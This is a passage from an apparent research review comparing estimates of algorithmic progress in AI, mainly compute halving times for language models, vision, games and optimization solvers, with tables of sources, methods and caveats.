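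No pair of models in the dataset shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, and Ho and colleagues point out that you wouldn't expect one to. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a 25,000-fold range. To show the full gain directly, a 2023 model near the bottom of that range would have to match the performance of a 2014 model near the top. Researchers in 2014 had no reason to train on that scale, and researchers with modern methods rarely publish models so small.

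That explains why the gain is missing from the data, but it doesn't make the extrapolation correct. The formula assumes that each year's progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, and some improvements clearly don't work that way. One is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. By Ho and colleagues' revised estimate, it saves a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. Some older networks are more efficient than transformers at small scale, and tricks that helped small models may stop helping large ones. A developer who applied every modern method to a very small model would probably save much less than 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, partly by extrapolating from experiments, that two scale-dependent changes,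 the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023.

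## Language model estimates since 2023

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and text-prediction loss has since become a poorer measure of progress. Developers now put much of their effort into post-training, in which a model that has already learned to predict text is taught to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training can make a model far more useful without lowering its loss on Wikipedia articles. Benchmark scores reflect such gains, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers the whole period.

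### One score from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, puts 179 models on one scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The score of model m on benchmark b follows this formula:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ImageNet formula, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The values are chosen to fit all the scores at once. This allows a comparison between two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on both sets of benchmarks.

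Capability has no natural unit, so the researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for which the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

A single number can't describe every model well. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers may also tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise. When capabilities were fitted separately to benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks that they don't, models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress. However, random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large.

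### Six times a year

To turn capability into compute, the researchers use a second formula, where F is the model's training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

The coefficient k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate, as in the earlier fits. The researchers therefore estimated k from families of Meta models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168.

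A doubling of compute therefore adds 0.168 × 0.693 = 0.116 units of capability. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to 2.6 doublings of compute. The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months, compared with the eight months usually quoted for 2012 to 2023.

The result depends heavily on k.

| Source of k | k | Yearly reduction in compute | Halving time |
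|---|---|---|---|
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 6.0 months |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 2.8 months |

The first row probably understates progress, because fitting one line through all the models attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The researchers find the last row suspicious. They can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from extra compute, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, the range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50 (a halving time of 2.1 months). The central estimate of k is based on only twelve models, so the sixfold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

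The researchers also tracked the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability. The two groups differ because a developer can take the lead in capability by spending more on compute. Compute needs in the high-b group fell about ninefold a year, a halving time of 3.8 months.

As a check, the researchers looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. They sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide, took the first model in each band, and fitted a line through the later models that set new records for low compute. The yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, or a halving time of 3.6 months. The reduction was threefold in the band from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400-fold in the band from 1.2 to 1.5. Algorithms are unlikely to have improved so differently at neighboring levels, and the researchers call the check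 unreliable.

### Catching up with an existing model

The shortest recent halving times come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise, due to better algorithms, in the best capability that anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

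Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress, since it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well old algorithms would have done with modern compute, and developers rarely run that experiment. Catch-up is also likely to be faster, because later developers know that the level can be reached and can learn from the first model's methods or train on its outputs. The first developer may also have used far more compute than necessary, as OpenAI probably did in Dota 2.

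Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far, using models from March 2023 to September 2025. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, halving every three months. A weighted average of the lines gave a 57-fold annual fall, with compute halving about every two months.

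The 57-fold average depends heavily on one unusual line. At a score of 45, the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level with much less compute about a week after xAI's Grok 3, the first model on the line. Dropping that line and keeping the other weights lowers the average to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold barely changes, so it summarizes these data better.

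Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with extra compute. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median as before, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thinks the method overestimates progress, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, but he agrees that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

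Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make progress look faster. Each line follows the models with the least compute, so a model with underestimated compute is likely to end up on it. Scher's early drafts showed progress of around 200-fold a year until a few estimates were corrected by hand.

Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold reduction in compute a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which corresponds to a halving time of 2.8 months (1.6 to 12). Although they disagree about method, Scher and Shah made fairly similar forecasts of how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model, would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall and Shah about 13-fold.

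### What the compute figures leave out

Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT language model. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, a 33-fold reduction. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore saves compute for developers who already have the large model, but it reveals little about how to train the large model with less compute.

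Synthetic data has a similar effect. A large model can write or select training text for a smaller one, and the usual compute estimate covers only the smaller model's training.

The Rosetta Stone paper excluded models known to be distilled, to measure how capability depends on a model's own training compute. Some distilled models probably remain, because developers often don't disclose distillation. Including the known ones lowered the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year. Scher included distilled models, arguing that later developers will normally have earlier models to learn from. That makes sense for predicting how soon others can match a model, but distillation doesn't give the same gain to a developer trying to surpass the best existing model.

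Most of the estimates count only the compute used in pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, and leave out post-training. Suppose an old model used 100 units of pre-training compute and a new one matches it with 10 units, then uses another 10 in post-training. The estimate would show a tenfold reduction when the true reduction is fivefold. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, but little public data exists to check this, and Grok 4 is a known exception.

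Reasoning models complicate the estimates further because they use more compute per answer. Epoch researchers have estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is compute that moved to answering, much as chess and Go programs can make up for less training with more search.

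Scher's comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen series shows both effects. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher when allowed to reason at length. That gives a halving time of a little over two months. But the newer model cost more to run on the benchmarks, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens. Without post-training, the two models were about equally capable.

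### Retraining language models at small scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They trained small LSTMs, the main type of language network before the transformer, and small transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each type of network.

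Researchers changed one part of a transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The parts included the optimizer, the normalization and the way the network represents word order. No single change halved the compute needed, and learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. A 7.9-fold reduction is about three halvings, compared with more than fourteen for a 22,000-fold reduction. Over 2012 to 2023, that is one halving about every 44 months.

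The experiments left out several sources of progress, so the group added rough estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total gain to 76-fold, a halving time of 21 months. The gain they were trying to explain was 290 times larger.

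### Gains that appear at larger scale

The MIT group then trained both types of network at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, its advantage is larger at lower loss targets. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the easier of two loss targets and 29 times as much to reach the harder one. By the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

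By contrast, improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved a roughly constant factor of compute at every scale tested. A transformer with four of its parts returned to earlier designs had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

To estimate the gain at the scale of real models, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

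| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate. This total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023, or a halving time of 11 months for large models. The same algorithms have a halving time of 44 months on small models.

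The estimate extrapolates the fitted curves far beyond the experiments. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need over 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten million times the compute of the largest experiments, which Epoch AI puts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the fit fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or halving times of about 15 to 9 months. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might shrink the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence for any particular total gain.

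The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had followed a rule, from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, that gave too much compute to model size and too little to data. Ho and colleagues' estimate was only 1.6-fold even at PaLM's larger scale, so at least some developers probably did not follow the rule closely.

The gain also depends on which model sets the target. The 3,360-fold figure is how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a modern transformer with a 2023 budget. If the target is instead the performance of an LSTM with that budget, the fitted curves give a saving of only about 400-fold. The two kinds of chess match that Christiano proposed differ for the same reason.

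The choice of baseline can determine whether an estimate shows any progress. In one example, each model in a series of mixture-of-experts transformers uses more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. The 63% rate comes entirely from growing compute budgets, because the algorithm doesn't change after the first model.

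Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which similarly found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) treats this pattern as weak evidence against extrapolating past rates of algorithmic progress.

### Better data and the estimates of 2026

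In the 2026 Epoch article, Ho's best guess is that training compute needs fall about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range of 2.1 to 12 months. He stresses how uncertain this estimate is. His 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time, and he cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

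Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could sustain such a pace. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient. The two networks aren't different enough to make that plausible. He thinks growing scale explains part of the gap and better training data explains much of the rest. Scale alone can't account for the most recent gains, since capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

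Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The MIT group, drawing on other researchers' comparisons, found a smaller role for data. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the developers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

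Patel and Han compared the effects of model and data improvements in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on September 8, 2026. They tested model designs from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model with modern components. Their datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to recent collections such as UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful text. Data improvements mattered more in their small-scale experiments, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less between 2019 and 2024.

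The MIT group's 2.1-fold yearly rate comes from a revised version of their paper that cites Patel and Han, so it dates from September 2026 or later. It is much slower than Ho's tenfold guess, but it describes pre-training up to 2023 and excludes gains from better data, while Ho's guess describes recent models and includes gains from data and post-training.

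## Games against vision and language with method and period matched

Recent estimates for language models put the halving time at three to five months, about as short as the four months that Hernandez and Brown found for Go. Over longer periods, the estimates for both fields reach two years or more, so almost any ranking is possible depending on which figures are compared. The table lists the main estimates in months. A dagger (†) marks a halving time calculated from published numbers rather than published directly.

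| Comparison | Source | Years | Resource | Method | Halving time | Interval or main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating lists | Grace | four decades to 2013 | Search compute | Rating gains minus hardware's share | 29† | 10 to 96, for 30 to 80 Elo points per hardware doubling |
| Chess, Fritz and Stockfish 8 | hippke | 1995 to about 2016 | Search compute | Equal-strength match | 43† | At 1995 strength |
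| Chess, Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | hippke | about 25 years to 2021 | Search compute | Equal-strength match | 31† | Rebel had modern compute |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 and 13 | *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 2013–2021 | Search compute | Equal-strength match | 19† | Omits the evaluator's training |
| Chess, all Stockfish versions | *Estimating Idea Production* | 2013–2024 | Search compute | Elo gains converted to compute | 15 or 19† | Unclear whether the growth rate is compounded |
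| Go, ranks against people | Grace | three decades to 2013 | Search compute | Rating gains minus hardware's share | 24† | 12 to 48, depending on the value of a stone |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Hernandez and Brown | one year to 2018 | Training compute | Pair of systems | 4 | About 16 days if dated by preprint |
| Go, AlphaZero and KataGo | Wu | 2017–2019 | Training compute | Pair of systems | 2.6† | Assumes ELF OpenGo was as efficient and strong as AlphaZero |
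| Dota 2, OpenAI Five and Rerun | Hernandez and Brown | two months in 2019 | Training compute | Pair of systems | 0.8 (25 days) | About 4.5 if timed from the start of each run |
| Limit poker, CFR and CFR+ | CFR+ papers | 2007–2014 | Compute to solve the game | Pair of algorithms | 25† | Depends on the accuracy required |
| No-limit poker, Baby Tartanian8 and Modicum | Brown and colleagues | 2016–2018 | Compute before play | Pair of systems | 2† | Some compute moved into play |
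| Atari, matching four older agents | Dorner | 2015–2020 | Samples | Published learning curves | 10 to 18 | Varies with the agent to match |
| Atari, DQN and EfficientZero | EfficientZero paper | 2015–2021 | Samples | Pair of systems | 9† | 26 games, median score only |
| Atari, Agent57 and its successor | Kapturowski and colleagues | 2020–2023 | Samples | Pair of systems | 5† | Agent57 was the first to beat the human reference on every game |
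| Atari, EfficientZero and BBF | Schwarzer and colleagues | 2021–2023 | GPU time | Pair of systems | 9 or less† | GPU time only roughly tracks arithmetic |
| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training compute | Retraining | 16 | 13 to 19 if the gain is off by a factor of two |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2015–2019 | Training compute | Retraining | 17 | 9 to 16 when recalculated |
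| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2017 | Inference compute | Pair of systems | 15 | Very few data points |
| ImageNet, all accuracies | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Training compute | Statistical fit | 9 | 4 to 25 |
| Translation, Seq2Seq and Transformer | Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Training compute | Pair of systems | 6 | Seq2Seq was an ensemble |
| Translation, GNMT and Transformer | Hernandez and Brown | 2016–2017 | Training compute | Pair of systems | 4 | Under 3 by publication date |
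| Language, all models | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute | Statistical fit | 8 | 5 to 14 |
| Language, matching older models | Ho and colleagues | 2019–2023 | Training compute | Published results at a fixed loss | 6 to 15 | Few models qualify |
| Language, LSTM to modern transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute | Retraining | 44† for small models, 11† for large ones | The figure for large models is an extrapolation |
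| Language, many benchmarks | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Training compute | Statistical fit | 4.6† | 2.1 to no progress |
| Language, catching up with earlier models | Scher | 2023–2025 | Training compute | Published results at a fixed score | 2.8† | 1.6 to 12 |
| Mixed integer programming | Grace | 1991–2007 | Solving time | Old and new solvers on one machine | 12 | Problems chosen after the speedup |
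| Mixed integer programming | Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Solving time | Old and new solvers on old and new machines | 40† | Omits much of the progress on the hardest problems |
| Linear programming | Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Solving time | Old and new solvers on old and new machines | 72† | Varies with the problem |

### The same method in different fields

Three kinds of study exist for both games and other fields, and the years overlap well enough for a rough comparison.

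| Method | Games | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning old and new systems, seven to eleven years apart | Chess, 19† | ImageNet, 16 | Small networks, 44† |
| Comparing two landmark systems, one to three years apart | Go, 4 | ImageNet records a year apart, 13† and 47† | Translation, 4 and 6 |
| Following published results over several years | Atari, 10 to 18 | ImageNet, 9 | Text prediction, 8 |

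The three-month gap between chess and ImageNet is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Epoch researchers convert the Elo gains of successive Stockfish versions into compute and find that the engine's efficiency grew 55% a year between 2013 and 2024. If that is a rate in log points, the halving time is 15 months, one month shorter than ImageNet's 16. If it is a compound rate, the halving time is 19 months, the same as in the match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

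The two tests also use different performance levels, the old network's accuracy for ImageNet and the new engine's strength for the 32-fold chess ratio. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suggests that measuring at the new engine's strength can make the ratio larger. The smaller Stockfish check, which fixed positions per move instead of time, is closer to the ImageNet test. It gives a doubling time of 20 months, but from only ten games.

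Among the landmark pairs, efficiency doubled much faster in both Go and translation than on ImageNet, so whatever made the Go pair fast is not unique to games.

Progress looks slowest on Atari in the published results, although Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for ImageNet, 4 to 25 months, contains the whole Atari range. The methods also differ more in this comparison than in the others. Dorner compared agents at a fixed score, while the figures of eight months for language and nine months for ImageNet come from fitted formulas, which gave shorter halving times than direct comparisons in both domains. The retrained ImageNet series, which covers roughly the same years as the Atari data, may be a fairer comparison. In that series, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 17 months from GoogLeNet in September 2014 to EfficientNet in May 2019, slower than three of Dorner's four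 Atari estimates.

No ranking holds across all three methods. Vision improves slightly faster than games in the long reruns and the published trends, but much more slowly in the short pairs. Language matches Go in the short pairs and improves faster than Atari in the published trends, but has the slowest figure when researchers retrain small networks. Extrapolating that experiment to large networks gives a doubling time of 11 months, which would put language first. Only the pairs of systems a short time apart support the idea that games improve fastest, and translation improves equally fast in those pairs.

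The older game estimates, 24 to 43 months per halving for chess and Go programs, cover periods that began well before 2012. They can't be matched because there is no vision or language series for those decades.

### The length and date of the window

ImageNet is the best place to check how much the length of the period changes the halving time. Its first 28 months, from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, give a halving time of 13 months, or 11 if the gap counts as two years, compared with 15.4 for all seven years. But the first window could have been unusually calm. The six record-setting networks make 15 pairs of an earlier and a later system, and the table groups their halving times by the time between the two systems.

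| Time between the two networks | Number of pairs | Shortest† | Median† | Longest† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 5 | 3 months | 13 months | 47 months |
| 2 to 4 years | 5 | 13 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| Over 4.5 years | 5 | 14 months | 16 months | 17 months |

Short windows give erratic results, but the errors go in both directions and the median hardly changes. A short window therefore does not by itself explain the four-month halving time in Go. The fastest of the three ImageNet pairs between 11 and 15 months apart has a halving time of 13 months. The Go figure must have another cause, such as an unusually inefficient first system or the choice of which pairs to report.

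The choice of years can matter more than the number of years. Ho and colleagues describe a review of linear programming in which successive versions of the CPLEX solver became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, a halving time of about eight months. Between 2001 and 2020, the halving time for linear programming algorithms was six years. Different test problems may explain part of the slowdown, but the gap is far larger than the differences between chess, Atari, ImageNet and language, whose multi-year figures since 2012 mostly fall between 8 and 19 months.

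Progress in mixed integer programming slowed too. Hernandez and Brown extended Grace's analysis with a benchmark of 1,892 problems and found that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for about two decades. The benchmark came from the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, who had a reason to show fast progress. But it counted any search that ran past 30,000 seconds as 30,000, which made the older solvers look faster than they were and so understated progress. Koch and colleagues' tests found a doubling time of 40 months for 2001 to 2020.

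Comparing chess before 2010 with language models after 2020 would mix differences between the fields with differences between the periods. Even within chess, the halving time was 29 months in Grace's long-run figures and 19 months for Stockfish after 2013.

### Matching the resource

Search compute, Atari frames and training compute are different resources, so equal halving times don't necessarily mean equal progress. Some of the vision and language results can be recalculated using the resource measured in the game studies.

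| Resource | Games | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|
| Compute while the system is in use | Chess, 19† | ImageNet, 15 at AlexNet's accuracy and 13 at ResNet-50's |
| Examples processed in training | Atari, 10 to 18 | ImageNet, 19†; text prediction, 9† |
| Training compute | Go, 4 (one year) | Translation, 4 (one year); ImageNet, 16 (seven years) |

The doubling time for inference efficiency is four to six months shorter on ImageNet than in chess. Hernandez and Brown calculated the ImageNet doubling times from an 18-fold saving in compute over five years and a tenfold saving over three and a half. Each of these figures depends on one pair of networks, so the difference from chess is tentative.

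The ImageNet figure for examples comes from the number of passes through the training photographs, which fell from 90 for AlexNet to 4 for EfficientNet. Most of the drop came by 2014, when GoogLeNet needed only 8 passes. The number halved every 8 months until then, and only once more in the next four and a half years. Atari's doubling time of 10 to 18 months is shorter than ImageNet's seven-year average of 19 months but longer than the 8 months of the first two years.

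Showing a vision model a photograph it has already seen is closer to a learning step, in which an agent replays stored experience, than to a new Atari frame. Comparing photographs with frames is still reasonable for the DQN variants behind most of the Atari records. They made the same number of updates per frame, so the number of learning steps they needed fell about as fast as the number of frames. The comparison would not be reasonable for agents like the retuned Rainbow, which learn many times from each frame.

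The nine-month figure for language is the data-halving time from the first version of Ho and colleagues' study. It includes gains from better text, which have no equivalent in Atari because the game supplies the data and researchers can't make it cleaner.

Dorner's simulated robot tasks are the best control for the resource being measured, because he counted samples and used the same method for both these tasks and Atari. The average doubling times were 11 months when the algorithms used the simulator's internal state and 5 months when they used pixels. Robot control is neither vision nor language, and the pixel figure covers a short period. Still, the samples needed for Atari fell no faster than those needed for the robot tasks.

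Correcting for resources usually lengthens the halving times for games. If the trade-off between training and search that Jones measured in Hex also applied to chess, a doubling of training compute over eight years would raise the chess figure from 19 months to 25, and a tenfold increase to more than seven years. A modest rise in compute per Atari frame would lengthen the Atari figure from 11 months to about 15. But the ImageNet figure may also be too short. Allowing for the smoother learning-rate schedule could lengthen the figure for the period up to 2018 to between 20 and 28 months, longer than the uncorrected chess figure.

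### Why some game results are so fast

The short pairs in Go and Dota 2 compare one laboratory's new system with its own earlier one. Hernandez and Brown gave this as a reason to treat those rates separately from the image and translation results. But Google built Seq2Seq, GNMT and the Transformer, so the fast translation pairs also compare one developer's systems. A team improving its own system knows where the first attempt wasted compute, including unpublished details.

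KataGo weakens this explanation, because Wu worked outside DeepMind and Facebook and KataGo still needed about 50 times less compute than Facebook's ELF OpenGo. KataGo, AlphaZero and Rerun all followed systems that used very large amounts of compute. Waste in the first system therefore probably matters more than whether the same people built both.

Some of the gains in games may also come from techniques that don't work elsewhere. In Wu's tests, techniques specific to Go accounted for a factor of 2.6 out of a total saving of 9.1, or 43% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Hernandez and Brown describe the ideas behind the ImageNet gains, such as residual connections and normalization, as relatively independent of the task. Designers have more to exploit when a program plays a single game with fixed rules, which may have raised the rate of improvement in Go. However, a few ablations in one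 program are not enough to establish that games differ from vision in general.

People also choose benchmarks that show progress. Hernandez and Brown note that every task they measured had attracted heavy investment and, by general agreement, seen large progress. Dorner picked popular tasks, reasoning that the attention they receive makes them somewhat representative of the field, but that attention probably also makes progress on them faster than average.

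A broader sample of algorithms suggests that the choice of problem can matter a lot. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, many of which had stagnated. For problems with a million inputs, only 30 to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware. By contrast, the multi-year estimates for chess, Atari and ImageNet since 2012 are all faster than a two-year hardware doubling. The choice of problems has clearly raised the figures, but no one has measured whether it raised them more for games than for vision or language.

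### Earlier comparisons across fields

In 2024, Ho and colleagues put many of these estimates on one chart, with a line at two years for Moore's law. They concluded that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling compute every one to two years, and they placed language among the fastest fields, alongside vision and reinforcement learning (the method behind game-playing agents). The chart shows how widely the estimates vary, but it puts samples, training compute and solving time on the same axis. It also plots one source's estimates separately for problems of a thousand to a billion inputs, so part of the spread comes from problem size.

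Hernandez and Brown suspected in 2020, without much confidence, that image recognition, language and games would turn out to improve at similar rates. The longer series published since are consistent with that.

Research effort also grew at different rates in different fields, and efficiency should improve faster where effort grows faster. *Estimating Idea Production* adjusts for this by estimating the returns to research effort, r. When effort doubles, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^r, so r = 1 means that efficiency doubles too. The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. A fuller model allows for random jumps and for ideas becoming harder to find.

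The measure of effort is the number of Fishtest runs for chess and the number of people publishing on the subject for the other fields. The growth rates for the other fields are calculated from the published values of r.

| Field | Years | Time for efficiency to double | Yearly growth in effort | r by simple division | r from the fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89%† | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
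| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58%† | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9%† | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8%† | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 15 or 19 months† | 23% | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |

The ranges in the last column run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Vision improved slightly faster than reinforcement learning, but its research community also grew much faster. Relative to research effort, reinforcement learning improved slightly more, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference means little.

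Chess has the second-highest returns by simple division, above vision and reinforcement learning, but the lowest in the fuller model. The Stockfish data contain 255 measurements, enough for the fuller model to correct the simple estimate. Each of the other fields has only one data point, an average growth rate, so the fuller model's estimates for them mostly stay near the simple ones. The apparent gap between chess and the AI fields may therefore come from differences in data quality.

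The SAT row is weaker than it looks because its two-year doubling time was inferred rather than measured directly. The Epoch researchers took the finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware and assumed that hardware doubled every two years. If hardware had instead doubled every 53 months, as in Koch and colleagues' tests of mathematical solvers, the simple estimate of r would fall from 4.2 to 1.9, below the simple estimate for chess.

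Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives the most weight to Stockfish because it has the best data. One caveat in the summary is that the vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement learning data measure sample efficiency, while finding out whether automated research could speed itself up requires data on the efficiency of running a system.

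In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill later added language models to the comparison. Their central estimates of r are above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language, with language highest, but the intervals are wide and overlap. They also made a separate estimate for OpenAI, where compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research input, the company's total input roughly tripled each year. That spending, which has no equivalent in the Stockfish data, may explain much of language models' short halving time, about eight months by this measure.

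Adjusting for effort is difficult because research in one field often helps another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which came largely from computer vision and are now common in language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero also used them. Counting only the people who publish in a field therefore leaves out some of the work behind its progress, and counting everyone who contributed would give nearly the same number for every field.
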